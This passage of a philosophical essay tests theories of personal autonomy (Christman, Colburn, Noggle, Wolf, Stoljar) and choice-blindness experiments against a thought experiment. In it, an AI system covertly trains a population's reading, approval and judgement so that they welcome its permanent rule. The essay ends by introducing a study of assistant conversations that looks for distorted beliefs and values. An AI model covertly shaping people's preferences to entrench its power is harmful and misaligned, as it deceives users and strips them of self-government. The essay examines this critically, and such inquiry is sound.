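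He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and people come out wanting ice cream. They think they want it because it's delicious. If they learned about the advertisements, they could no longer believe that was the full explanation. Some would find reasons of their own for wanting ice cream, and others would disown the desire and experience it as an unwanted craving. Either way, the hidden frames would no longer explain a sincerely held preference.

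The influence has to depend on being hidden; it isn't enough that a person doesn't know about it. People seldom know exactly why they are hungry, but finding out wouldn't make the explanation false. By contrast, Crisp describes cosmetics that sell by appealing to an unconscious desire for adventure. An advertisement that openly told adventurous people to buy that brand would be laughable.

Colburn uses the idea to explain what is wrong with adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to fit the options they have. The standard case, from the philosopher Jon Elster, is the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox couldn't sincerely believe this while recognising that he believes it only because the grapes are out of reach. Someone who knowingly trains herself to want what she can have is different, because the process doesn't have to be hidden from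 her.

Colburn's and Christman's tests can give different results for the same person. Suppose a woman in the audience would laugh if she heard about the hidden frames, and would still buy the ice cream. She passes Christman's later test, because she wouldn't feel alienated from the desire. On Colburn's view, she lacked independence until she found out, however cheerfully she would have taken the news.

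The test may also find covert influence in too many cases. Some people in the Open population probably drifted towards what their friends thought. If one of them would have stopped agreeing with his friends once he noticed he was doing it to fit in, his view had a covert explanation, even though nobody planned it and nothing unusual happened to him. Colburn could accept this, since independence plausibly comes in degrees. But to tell the two populations apart, the test would then have to measure how much of a person's view covert influence explains.

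The test may also miss influence that works in the open. If the system announced that it would reward approval, and people still learned to approve, the explanation for their approval was never covert. Colburn presents the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition of independence, so he can still object to such a programme on other grounds.

### Preferences about how preferences change

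Christman and Colburn both rely on people caring about how they come to want things. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call such attitudes preference-change preferences and argue that they matter for judging how AI systems influence their users. These preferences differ from second-order desires. A man who wants to enjoy opera has a second-order desire, while his willingness to acquire the taste by going to performances but not by taking a drug is a preference-change preference.

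Christman makes a similar distinction when he discusses falling in love. Someone might fall in love with a person she had not wanted to love. He writes that her autonomy depends on her attitude toward how she came to be in love, whoever she loves.

Disclosure can serve as a test because people judge a history by these preferences once they know it. People can also hold these preferences before the change begins. If a woman said at thirty that she never wanted a machine to train her opinions, and a machine trained her opinions at forty, her earlier wish is evidence that she would have resisted, and the training can't have altered that wish.

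But preferences about change can change for good reasons. A man who despised therapy in his twenties may be right in his forties to value what it did for him, and he shouldn't be held to his earlier view for ever. The 1991 test gives priority to the earlier preference, and the later test gives priority to the present one. Neither priority looks right in every case, because we want to know whether the person changed her mind about the process for reasons of her own.

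### Three people learn the truth

Suppose three members of the Shaped population, Rosa, Tom and Lena, receive the same accurate account of how the system selected their reading, rewarded approval and trained their habits of judgement.

Rosa recoils, feels that her support for the arrangement was never hers, and wants to be rid of it. She fails Christman's later test, and would have failed it before she learned the truth, because the test concerns how she would respond to the truth whether or not she knows it. She very likely fails the 1991 test too, since someone who reacts like this would probably have resisted the training if she had noticed it. But an observer would have to check what she is rejecting. If she is furious with the system for deceiving her but still thinks the arrangement is the best on offer, she resembles the piano player, and her endorsement passes the later test.

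Tom is not much bothered. He would rather the system had left him alone, but he has reconsidered the arrangement and still likes it, so he passes the later test. He may fail the original test, because he might well have resisted at the time. On Colburn's view, Tom's support was not independent while it depended on hidden influence, but it may become independent if he now has reasons that would support it without the training.

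How many people like Tom pass depends on how strong alienation must be for someone to fail, which is the ambiguity that Quante identified. Suppose that, of every 90 people who welcome the arrangement, disclosure would leave 20 disgusted by their own support, 30 uneasy about it and 40 content. If only deep alienation counts, 20 fail and 70 pass. If any alienation counts, 50 fail and 40 pass. Christman's wording doesn't settle which threshold applies, so it leaves open whether most of these people pass.

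The habits of judgement that the system trained in Lena include the conviction that people think better under expert guidance. When she learns about the training, she is grateful and sees a wise institution taking care of her. She would say the same next week, in a good mood or a bad one, and after reading the objections. Her attitudes are consistent, and she can reflect on them and act on them.

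She passes both versions of Christman's basic test. Knowing the history of her support wouldn't make her feel alienated from it, and if the gratitude came early in the training, she would not have resisted the rest of the training. Colburn's condition is little help either, because she still supports it after being told why she does.

Christman anticipates this problem in *Autonomy and Personal History*, where he discusses a similar proposal by Robert Young. On Young's proposal, a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning how she acquired it. Christman objects that strong enough conditioning could make her identify with the desire anyway. He makes the same point against theories that require a person's whole life to be coherent, because someone could manipulate an entire life in a coherent way. To guard against such cases, his own theory rules out factors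 that inhibit or distort reflection.

### Whether the ban on distorted reflection excludes Lena

Christman wants his account to be neutral about values, so that people with very different ways of living can count as autonomous (Schnieder 2012, *Die Funktion der Non-Alienation-Bedingung in John Christmans Autonomiekonzeption*). He therefore can't exclude Lena by saying that gratitude for being trained is a bad attitude, and has to object to how she reflects instead.

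In 1991, Christman described the disqualifying factors as ones that "cloud a person's normal ability to reflect at all", as drugs and emotional stress do. An investigator can detect these factors without first deciding whether anyone is autonomous, so excluding them doesn't make the test circular. But the exclusion doesn't apply to Lena, who is thinking clearly.

Christman's later, broader wording rules out distorting factors that "guarantee that the self-appraisal in question has a particular result". This sounds more like Lena's training. An investigator could check for it, without first deciding whether she is autonomous, by describing to her a range of possible pasts, including one in which the system trained people to favour whatever earned its owner the most money. If she would accept her support for the arrangement in light of each one, then J_s(h) has the same value for every h. We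 would then learn nothing from disclosing her real history, because she would have approved whatever it had been.

However, firm values can produce the same pattern. A man who opposes torture would probably go on opposing it whatever he learned about how he came to do so, and it would be absurd to call his reflection distorted for that reason. But he can usually still tell better upbringings from worse ones, and would be sorry to learn that his father had beaten the conviction into him. Equal approval of every process by which anyone could have shaped her would be a much better sign that Lena's reflection is distorted than her loyalty to the arrangement is. A crude version of Lena who approved of them all equally would therefore fail the test without any circularity.

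A more carefully trained Lena might condemn the profit-seeking system, disapprove of cults and have intelligent things to say about bad schools, but make an exception for the system that trained her because she thinks it really was wise. She distinguishes between processes, but by a standard she got from the system that trained her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that an oppressed person's judgements about herself may be as tainted as her everyday decisions. To say that Lena's reflection is distorted, Christman needs an account of what her undistorted reflection would be like.

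This kind of test can be circular. It counts a person's endorsement as autonomous if the endorsement would survive undistorted reflection on its history. If "undistorted" means that the standards she uses in reflecting are really her own, we have to know whether they are hers before we can apply the test, which is the question the test was supposed to answer.

Christman's list of distorting factors suggests a way to avoid the circularity. It includes educational backgrounds that severely limit people's opportunities to raise questions and reach "minimally independent" conclusions. The test would be circular again if "independent" meant autonomous. But an investigator could look into the opportunities directly, by finding out whether Lena's teachers answered her objections, whether she ever met anyone who disagreed, and what consequences she faced for doubting. These are historical facts,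 and severe limits on her opportunities would count against her endorsement however grateful she was. Christman can exclude many people like Lena on this basis, but the test is then no longer purely subjective, because some histories disqualify a value regardless of what the person thinks of them, much as they do on Mele's test.

Even this test misses some people. The system could have trained Lena to find its critics unconvincing before giving her every opportunity to question it. Whether that training counts as distortion depends again on what we compare her with. If a woman was forty when the system began, we can at least ask how her earlier self would have reacted with a clear head. If she had chosen the training in advance, Christman's exception would apply to her.

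Someone born under the system has no such earlier self. In 1991 Christman assumed that his model applied to adults whose childhoods had not been manipulative, and admitted that this was "a highly artificial assumption". He thought people could still assess their upbringing by looking back and asking whether they would have wanted it to form them. But Lena's granddaughter would be assessing her upbringing by standards that came from it.

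## When the standards used in reflection were shaped too

Lena's granddaughter has an extreme version of a problem everyone has. Any test that ends in a person's own judgement relies on the standards she judges by, and her history shaped those standards too. She can examine them only by using other standards, which her history also shaped.

### A regress into the past

Suppose a woman approves of the arrangement by standards S₀. For her approval to count as self-government, it seems S₀ must be her own. Wald (2010), in *Barriers to Self-Rule*, follows the philosopher Robert Noggle in calling this the ab initio requirement: whatever makes an attitude autonomous must itself be autonomous. To establish that S₀ is her own, she needs standards S₁ by which she approves of S₀, then S₂ by which she approves of S₁, and so on. This regress goes back through her life rather than up through orders of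 desire as in Frankfurt's theory.

The chain has three possible shapes:

- It never ends, which is impossible in a finite life.
- It forms a loop in which S₀ and S₁ approve of each other. Standards that someone implanted together could then certify one another.
- It stops at standards that no further standards approve.

If the regress of standards stops, it would ideally stop at something unshaped. Wald follows Christman's test back into childhood to see whether the regress could stop there. A very young child has no standards by which to accept or resist her upbringing. There is also no fact about which standards she would have had without any upbringing, because human beings don't develop without one. And her adult standards, like those of Lena's granddaughter, came from her upbringing.

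Wald also considers desires that depend little on upbringing, such as those for food and sleep. They are too basic to support a varied life, let alone a view about government. It is also not clear that an unshaped value would be any more a person's own. If a woman woke up with a preference that nothing had caused, it would be odd to call it more her own than one she got from her mother.

A person can't have created herself either, because she would already have had to exist to do it. Cushing (2017), in *Self made*, quotes the philosopher Susan Wolf's remark that "literal self-creation is not just empirically, but logically, impossible."

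So people can be autonomous even if their standards were shaped, since otherwise nobody would be autonomous. For this reason, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) rejects the demand that people create their values from nothing.

The alternative is to give up the ab initio requirement and accept that autonomy can develop out of things that aren't autonomous, much as life developed out of matter that wasn't alive. But then we need some other way to tell good beginnings from bad ones.

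### Noggle's core self

In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), Noggle compares some losses of autonomy to a usurper taking power from within a state. An addiction or an implanted desire can take control of a person even though it is inside her own head. The comparison doesn't fit a small child, who doesn't yet have a governing self to overthrow.

As Wald reconstructs the view, a person has a core of stable desires, which she uses to evaluate a periphery of desires that change easily. The core also changes, but usually under its own direction, for instance when she finds that two deep commitments conflict and gives one up. Indoctrination or a head injury can violate her autonomy by changing the core without such direction. Nothing can violate her autonomy before she has a core, and once she has one, whatever her upbringing put into it is autonomous by definition. Noggle grants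 that a different upbringing might have produced a better self, but he denies that this makes the actual one less autonomous.

This ends the regress, but it has a strange consequence for the Shaped population. A woman who was forty when the training displaced her core has a complaint, but her granddaughter's core formed under the system, so the granddaughter's approval counts as autonomous no matter how the system produced it. The system could therefore secure autonomous approval just by shaping people early enough.

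Even the older woman's complaint is limited, because Noggle treats authenticity as relative to a set of mental states. Her new values are alien to the core she had at forty but authentic to the one she has now. Wald applies this to Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed. Beth would probably protest if someone offered to restore her old values, just as her colleague Ann would protest at being turned into Beth. Such protests are a good reason not to re-educate the Shaped population by force, but they don't show that the first training left anyone's self-government intact.

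Noggle seems right that giving a child her first standards can't violate an earlier self. But some first standards are better to begin from than others, since some upbringings leave a child far less able to correct what she started with. Other philosophers have therefore looked for a condition that standards can meet without being approved by prior standards.

### Being able to question any value

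On the least demanding proposal, a woman's standards are hers, wherever they came from, if she can question any of them and drop the ones that fail. Since this ability isn't another value, nobody has to ask whether she endorses it. According to the Routledge entry, most theorists require that people be able to keep reflecting critically on their higher-order values, and accept that those values are inevitably contingent. Diana Meyers, whose view Wald adopts, describes autonomy as a set of skills for discovering what one wants, defining oneself and directing one's life. People have these skills to different degrees.

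In *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, Baumann (2008) describes Christman's suggestion that we check whether a person could realistically imagine choosing otherwise if she were in a position to sincerely value the alternative. Lena passes if she can imagine caring about elections as her dissenting neighbours do, and voting with them. If her training had made her stop thinking whenever the subject came up, she would fail.

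"Can drop" is ambiguous. On the weak reading, Lena can drop a value if she would do so whenever her other standards required it. She passes this test easily because they never require her to drop this one. On the strong reading, she must be able to drop a value when there is good reason to, whether or not it is a good reason by her present standards. This test would detect more of the training's influence, but it would no longer be minimal, since the investigator would need a view about what counts as a good reason.

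In the Routledge entry's example, a woman raised to believe that women should be subordinate to men reflects on her life and judges it good. The entry suggests that she lacks the capacity to reflect critically on her higher-order values, but the example shows only that she hasn't rejected them. A woman who had seriously considered equality and decided against it might judge her life good too.

*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* finds a similar dilemma in theories of rational self-appraisal in general: minimalist versions face fatal counterexamples, and robust ones exclude people we consider autonomous. It proposes instead that being autonomous means acting from one's substantive commitments. This doesn't help much with Lena, because she is fully committed to the arrangement.

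### Responding to reasons

Wolf accepts the strong reading's reliance on good reasons. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker 2010) quotes her example of JoJo at length. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He spends his childhood at his father's side and comes to share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison or torture chambers on a whim. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, his answer is a resounding yes.

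JoJo passes Frankfurt's test and Watson's, yet Wolf thinks it dubious that he is responsible for what he does. Nobody creates their own deepest self, so the fact that JoJo didn't create his can't explain why he differs from other people. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) replaces this apparently impossible requirement with sanity, by which she means the ability to know right from wrong and to appreciate the world for what it is. JoJo's upbringing left him without this ability, while most upbringings, which children choose just as little, allow it to develop. On this account the regress stops because responsibility depends on whether something outside a person's standards can correct them, not on who gave her those standards.

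Wolf is writing about responsibility. In *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (2020), Knutzen develops a similar view of autonomy, in which the capacity to track and pursue what genuinely matters comes first and authenticity is secondary.

We can apply the idea to Lena by supposing that the system stopped sending medicine to a poor district because treating the residents cost more than they produced. If Lena would see that this counts against the arrangement and reconsider her support, her standards respond to at least one reason that nearly everybody accepts. If she would instead conclude that the system must know best, her standards don't respond to that reason. An investigator could check this without first deciding whether permanent rule by an AI system is a good idea.

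Disputed reasons are harder for this account to handle. Perhaps it matters that people govern themselves even when they do it badly. If so, and Lena can't see that it matters, she fails the test. But her counterpart in the Open population may be equally unable to see it after thirty years of free argument, and then she fails too. If the arrangement really is the best one, the training might have made Lena better at recognising good reasons, and what was wrong with the training is then hard to explain on this account.

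Wolf's verdict on JoJo is also less widely shared than she assumed. Faraci and Shoemaker gave university students different versions of the story and asked them to rate JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.8 when the story didn't describe his upbringing, and 4.77 when it said he grew up with his father, cut off from the outside world. The isolated upbringing significantly lowered the rating, but it was still above 4, which meant "somewhat blameworthy".

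This may not count heavily against Wolf's principle. When Faraci and Shoemaker had taught the case, their students found it extremely hard to believe that JoJo couldn't recognise that torture is wrong. The survey participants may likewise have assumed, when they blamed him, that he could recognise this, although Wolf says he can't. If so, the result suggests that people think this inability is rare, which would still be a problem for Wolf, since she also attributes it to Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists. In addition, the ratings measured blame rather than autonomy.

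### Answering to others and trusting oneself

Other philosophers look at how a person relates to other people. They usually start with Thomas Hill's example of the deferential wife, which Knutzen describes. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and tends not to form interests or ideals of her own. Nobody forces her, and she is proud to serve him.

Andrea Westlund argues that an autonomous person holds herself answerable for the commitments that guide her. She must be disposed to treat other people's challenges as addressed to her and to respond on her own behalf, though she needn't have a polished defence. If a friend asks the deferential wife why her husband's wishes should settle everything, she can only report what her husband thinks. Another wife might hold on religious grounds that women should obey their husbands, and be willing to argue the point with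 anyone who asks. She meets Westlund's condition, so the condition doesn't rule out deference as a way of life. The condition ends the regress by requiring openness to questions from outside a person's own standards.

Paul Benson argues that autonomy requires a sense of one's own worth. He adapts the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband deliberately drives his wife to doubt her sanity. In Benson's version, the husband is a sincere nineteenth-century doctor who believes, as his profession does, that strong passions and an active imagination make a woman ill. His wife trusts the diagnosis and stops thinking she is competent to answer for what she does. Her desires may fit together, but she no longer sees herself as someone whose decisions count. Wald builds on this idea, arguing that an oppressive upbringing can undermine a person's trust in herself and so prevent her from using the skills Meyers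 describes.

Lena could pass or fail these tests. If she meets every objection by saying that the experts have considered it, she resembles the deferential wife. If she answers in her own words and cares whether her answer is good, she satisfies Westlund. Whether she satisfies Benson depends on how far her faith in expert guidance goes. She may only be modest about one subject, believing that most people, herself included, are bad at setting interest rates, or she may believe that nobody should take her opinion of anything seriously.

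These conditions would identify people whom the system had intimidated, but they are much less useful if it trained people to be articulate and confident. A system that praised Lena's judgement each time she agreed with it might leave her trusting herself more than the average member of any free society does. Westlund's condition also counts against people who are private or stubborn. A monk who won't discuss his vows with strangers doesn't seem to lack autonomy for that reason, so Westlund has to say which challenges a person may refuse to answer.

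Both conditions concern Lena's present attitudes and dispositions, so a perfectly matched counterpart gets the same verdict. Marina Oshana's account differs because, as Baumann explains, it includes a person's actual social position. On her account, an autonomous person must have an adequate range of options and be able to manage key aspects of her life despite others who might try to control her coercively. Two women with identical minds can differ in these respects. If the system still controls what the Shaped woman reads and she can't stop it, Oshana could deny that she is autonomous while accepting that her counterpart is.

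Wald objects to making autonomy depend on surroundings in this way. He thinks that if a demon moved an autonomous woman into a world it controlled but kept her experience exactly the same, her values would still be her own. This seems right about the values she arrived with, but less persuasive about values she forms later, when the demon decides what she finds out.

### Limits on what a person may value

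Natalie Stoljar argues that no condition on how a person holds a value is enough to make it autonomous. She starts from what she calls the feminist intuition, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous". A woman could accept such a norm, fit it to her other preferences and keep it after critical scrutiny. If her preference still isn't autonomous, the reason must be the norm's content.

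Stoljar supports this with the sociologist Kristin Luker's study of women who risked unwanted pregnancies. Many of them had weighed advantages and disadvantages, much as theories of rational reflection require. But some of the disadvantages existed only because of norms such as the idea that a respectable woman doesn't plan to have sex. Stoljar thinks these norms, rather than any failure of reasoning, undermined the women's autonomy.

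Wald points out that her wording would also excuse a man who oppresses women because he accepts the same norms. He restates the intuition to cover only norms that oppress the person who holds them. This version covers more than norms of femininity, which raises the question of whether it covers Lena's belief that ordinary people are unfit to govern themselves.

If that belief is an oppressive norm, her welcome isn't autonomous, and we don't need to trace her standards back any further. But the Open population holds the same belief, so its welcome isn't autonomous either. Its thirty years of argument make no difference, and no amount of further argument could have led anyone to accept the arrangement autonomously. We can therefore use Stoljar's approach to condemn what both populations welcome, but it doesn't explain why the training was worse than the argument.

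### Whether the tester's values decide the verdict

Wolf, Stoljar and, to a lesser extent, Westlund and Benson face the objection that who counts as autonomous depends on the tester's own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises it against theories that require independence from other people's authority: if someone can't autonomously choose to live under another's command, the theory reserves autonomy for ways of life that its proponents already approve of.

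Wald explains that people appeal to autonomy mainly when they think someone is making a mistake and want to know whether they should let her make it. If making the mistake were enough to show that she lacked autonomy, appealing to autonomy would protect only people who were already right. Such a theory could also be abused. An official in the Shaped population could apply Wolf's test using his own values and conclude that the dissenters are normatively insane because they can't appreciate how well the system governs.

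One reply distinguishes having a capacity from using it well. A person who can recognise good reasons is still autonomous when she misjudges them. Knutzen argues that views like his, properly understood, need not conflict with liberal politics. The distinction counts the ordinary mistaken voter as autonomous, but someone still has to decide when a mistake is so persistent that it shows incapacity, and people will tend to see incapacity in those they disagree with most.

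Another reply is to build few values into the account of autonomy. Benson's *weakly substantive* account restricts how a person regards herself but leaves her free to be a soldier, a nun or a housewife. The Stanford entry cites Fabian Freyenhagen's argument that such a view is compatible with political liberalism if reasonable people with different outlooks could all accept the values it contains. This works well in a society whose disagreements are genuine. But in the Shaped population, the system may have trained the outlooks themselves, so people's agreement on what autonomy requires would also result from the training.

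Defenders of substantive accounts can also reply that every account relies on some values. Content-neutral theorists value consistency and self-knowledge, which is why they exclude people who contradict or deceive themselves. This is true, but those requirements allow nearly every way of life and Stoljar's don't, so her account is the most vulnerable to the objection. Westlund's is the least vulnerable, because a person can answer for almost any commitment, and Westlund herself regards her account as content-neutral. Wolf can weaken the objection by testing people only on reasons that almost nobody disputes, such as the suffering in the district without medicine, but she would then have to suspend judgement about many of the people she calls insane.

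### Testing standards against one another

The proposals so far look for a place where the checking can stop. One might instead keep checking but never put everything in question at once. Suppose Lena has three standards:

- **A:** People think better under expert guidance.
- **B:** We should judge experts by their record.
- **C:** Nobody should train others to trust him when he gains from their trust.

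If she holds all three fixed, A persuades her to exempt her own system from C, which is how she passed Christman's later test.

In piecemeal testing, she sets A aside while she examines it and judges it by B and C. The training looks bad by C, since the system gained permanent power from the trust it taught. By B, she should ask how well the system had actually governed when she began to trust it. She may decide to keep A, but she has to defend it without assuming it. She can then examine B by the other two standards, and C after that, so that every standard is tested and she always has others to judge by.

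This improves on holding everything fixed. It resembles how people revise their values, and it can expose incomplete shaping, because any standard the system left untrained can be used to criticize the ones it trained. It also suits the Open population, whose members got their standards from many, often conflicting, sources.

### Shaping that was coherent throughout

A more thorough system would have trained B and C as well. Lena might then believe that only experts can interpret an expert's record, and that gaining from people's trust is harmless when the gain serves everyone. When she sets aside A, B and C in turn, she finds each time that the other two support the one she set aside.

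Piecemeal testing checks whether each of a person's standards is supported by all the others. The results depend only on what the standards are, so if each is supported, they all pass, whatever produced them. Like any structural test, piecemeal testing can't by itself expose shaping that was coherent throughout.

Wald gives an example in which someone is brainwashed to obey God and to believe that brainwashing is legitimate if it leads to obedience, so by her new standards what was done to her was legitimate. He contrasts this with brainwashing someone to value independent thought, which she could then use to criticise the brainwashing.

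Real people also learn new facts, which can disturb standards that were coherent when the training ended. Wald notes that the outside world influences beliefs in ways that owe little to upbringing. He argues that beliefs alone can't lead a person to condemn their upbringing, because the person must also care about what those beliefs reveal. But the standards that the training shaped may be what makes them care. If Lena supports the system because it keeps people healthy, and her neighbours start dying of a treatable disease, her own standards give her a reason to doubt it. To prevent this, the system must govern well, control what she finds out, or teach her to explain bad news away. If it governs well, she has no such failures to discover, but an investigator could look for the other two. New facts won't give her a reason for doubt if the training gave her a preference that is compatible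 with any facts, such as not caring whether people govern themselves.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, sets out a dilemma about whether a person can come to care about something that her standards give her no reason to value. If her new values continue her old ones, she is only working out what she already was. If they don't, the change happens to her and isn't her own doing. Callard's solution is that her efforts to change can depend on the values she is trying to acquire, rather than on her old ones. Ammann's Daniel, who fell asleep at the concert, worked at listening to jazz because he suspected it had a value he couldn't yet hear.

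Lena's granddaughter might read an old pamphlet about elections in the same spirit, sensing that it had mattered to someone without being able to say why. She would then be doing more than checking one trained standard against another. But she would need access to the pamphlet and enough curiosity to keep reading. If a system had trained that curiosity out of her, her standards would still agree perfectly with one another.

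## What self-reports, regret and comparison groups can reveal

An investigator who suspected that a system had shaped Lena's standards would probably begin by asking her why she supports the arrangement, how sure she is and whether she has any regrets. How much her answers help depends on how well people know their own attitudes and the reasons for them. Psychologists have studied this by misinforming people about choices they have just made.

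### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter swapped the photographs by sleight of hand, presented the face the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants objected to only 13% of the swaps. After most of the others, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call the failure to notice *choice blindness* and the made-up reasons *confabulation*.

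Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same trick on moral opinions, which are weightier than a preference between two strangers' faces. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some of the statements were on a paper slip attached to the first page. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email ought to be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it ought to be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

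Participants corrected a reversal, or said afterwards that it had felt wrong, in 47% of cases, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers judged that 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants missed 31% of the reversals of answers they had marked at the very end of the scale, so not all the missed reversals involved lukewarm opinions. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals.

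During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried to change how people meant to vote. They analysed results from 160 voters, who first stated their voting intention and then filled in a survey on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly prepared a second set of answers favouring the other side and stuck it over the original. The other 47 kept their own answers. When the experimenter asked the 113 voters to explain altered answers, they corrected only 22% of those answers. The experimenter and each voter then added up the answers, and 92% of the 113 accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp.

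Finally, the voters marked their voting intention again on a line 100 millimetres long. Those whose answers had been altered moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false total, while those whose answers had been left alone moved 1.7 millimetres towards the true one. Among voters with altered answers, 10% switched from one coalition to the other and 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. Hall and colleagues' headline figure, that 48% were willing to consider changing coalition, includes people who were undecided from the start, so it is less impressive than it looks.

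The change in voting intentions did not replicate in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential run-off, described in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017). Participants noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to explain, but none of those who had favoured a candidate changed their voting intention. An online version, which 3,106 people completed, told participants that an algorithm had found their opinions closer to those of the candidate they opposed. They failed to detect 55% of the altered answers, but the share who changed their voting intention was not significantly different between those with altered answers (5%) and those without (3.9%).

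Several things might explain the contrast. The Argentine election was highly polarised, and the online experiment moved answers only just across the midpoint and did not ask people to defend them aloud. Some participants in Buenos Aires said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, or that the questions had missed what they cared about. In the Swedish experiment, about half of those who resisted the false total mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. Votes may depend more on loyalties like these than on opinions about petrol taxes, and if so, changing those opinions would not change the vote.

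Choice blindness is common in these experiments, but how often people notice that their responses were altered varies. They detected 40.5% of 264 altered ratings in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* and corrected 61% of 161 altered answers in *Self-delivered misinformation*.

The experiments limit what interviews can prove about the two populations. A woman in the Shaped population who gives good reasons for the arrangement shows that she can defend it. Her answer is much weaker evidence that those reasons led her to endorse it, since people can produce good reasons for an answer they never gave. Likewise, a fluent defence from a woman in the Open population doesn't show that thirty years of argument produced her view.

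An investigator could use the trick as a test, by secretly reversing people's answers about the arrangement and counting how many object. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to treat an unnoticed reversal as a sign that someone had no real attitude to begin with, because that would imply that half of Swedes have no articulated views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. The test would be even less useful for finding manufactured endorsements, because it picks out people whose support is shallow, and years of training might make support very firm.

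### Arguing oneself into a view

A confabulated reason would matter less if people quickly forgot it. The studies of moral and political opinions described so far could not test this, because the experimenters explained the trick immediately. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before explaining it.

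The researchers recruited 150 people on a Swedish university campus and analysed results from 140, leaving out four who missed the second session and six whose equipment malfunctioned. Participants rated 12 policy proposals on a tablet, and the software moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read the answers out and confirmed them, while the rest also explained them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. They rated the same issues again a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The researchers told them about the alterations only after the final rating.

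Both groups' attitudes shifted, and the shift lasted at least a week. It was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people found the same. Participants with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but politically involved participants did not.

The effect may depend on the subject matter. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that people choosing between faces came to prefer the swapped face in the short term, but Strandberg and colleagues note that this effect was gone after a week. *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily". A week is also short compared with the decades in the example of the two populations.

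Still, the larger effect of giving reasons suggests one way the Shaped population's approval could have grown. Suppose the system rewarded a man for saying he approved of the arrangement and then asked him to write a few lines explaining why. He might come to believe what he wrote, and his reasons would then be partly an effect of his approval. It isn't obvious that this bypasses his capacities, because he uses his own reasoning throughout, but he reasons from the false belief that he already approved.

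### Noticing without saying so

All of this assumes that people who say nothing about a swap haven't noticed it. Grassi and colleagues think this assumption is often wrong. In two computer experiments, 64 people chose between paired pictures, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. They didn't warn participants that they would need to remember the pairs. At the end, they revealed the swaps and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

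With colour photographs, participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of the ones they had let pass. With faces, they objected to 60% and later identified 29% of the rest. Combining the experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed about 65% of the swaps they didn't report. Pupils widen in surprise, and participants' pupils widened more after a swap than after the correct picture, whether or not the participant said anything. Some participants said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others because they thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

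The 65% figure depends heavily on the photographs, which account for 115 of the 135 swaps in question. In the experiment with faces, participants also wrongly identified about 9% of the unswapped pairs as swapped, so a few of their correct answers were probably guesses. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that recognising a swap afterwards isn't quite the same as noticing it at the time, and that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand. However, they see no compelling reason why only people at a computer would notice a swap without speaking up.

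If they are right, many participants knew what they had chosen. Some went along with the experimenter, and others may simply have changed their minds. The experiments would then be weaker evidence that people don't know their own attitudes, but interviews would be no more trustworthy, because people might notice something wrong and not mention it. In the example, the members of both populations are assumed to be sincere, but in a real society whose government nobody can replace, someone who suspected that the system had trained her might well keep this to herself.

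Rieznik and colleagues found that participants were less confident in altered answers than in their own, even when they let the altered ones stand. An interviewer could therefore pick up signs of what people leave unsaid by asking how sure they are. But this difference in confidence appeared within minutes of the alteration, and the Shaped population has had years to become as sure of its view as the Open population is.

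### Distortion in conversations with an AI assistant

An investigator can look for signs of distorted values in what people say to a system they use every day, rather than deceiving them in a laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Anthropic.

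They look for three kinds of harm: inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are inauthentic to the person's values, and actions that conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An assistant might falsely convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her, without her realising it, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or she might ask it to write a public comment for her and submit it even though it doesn't express her position.

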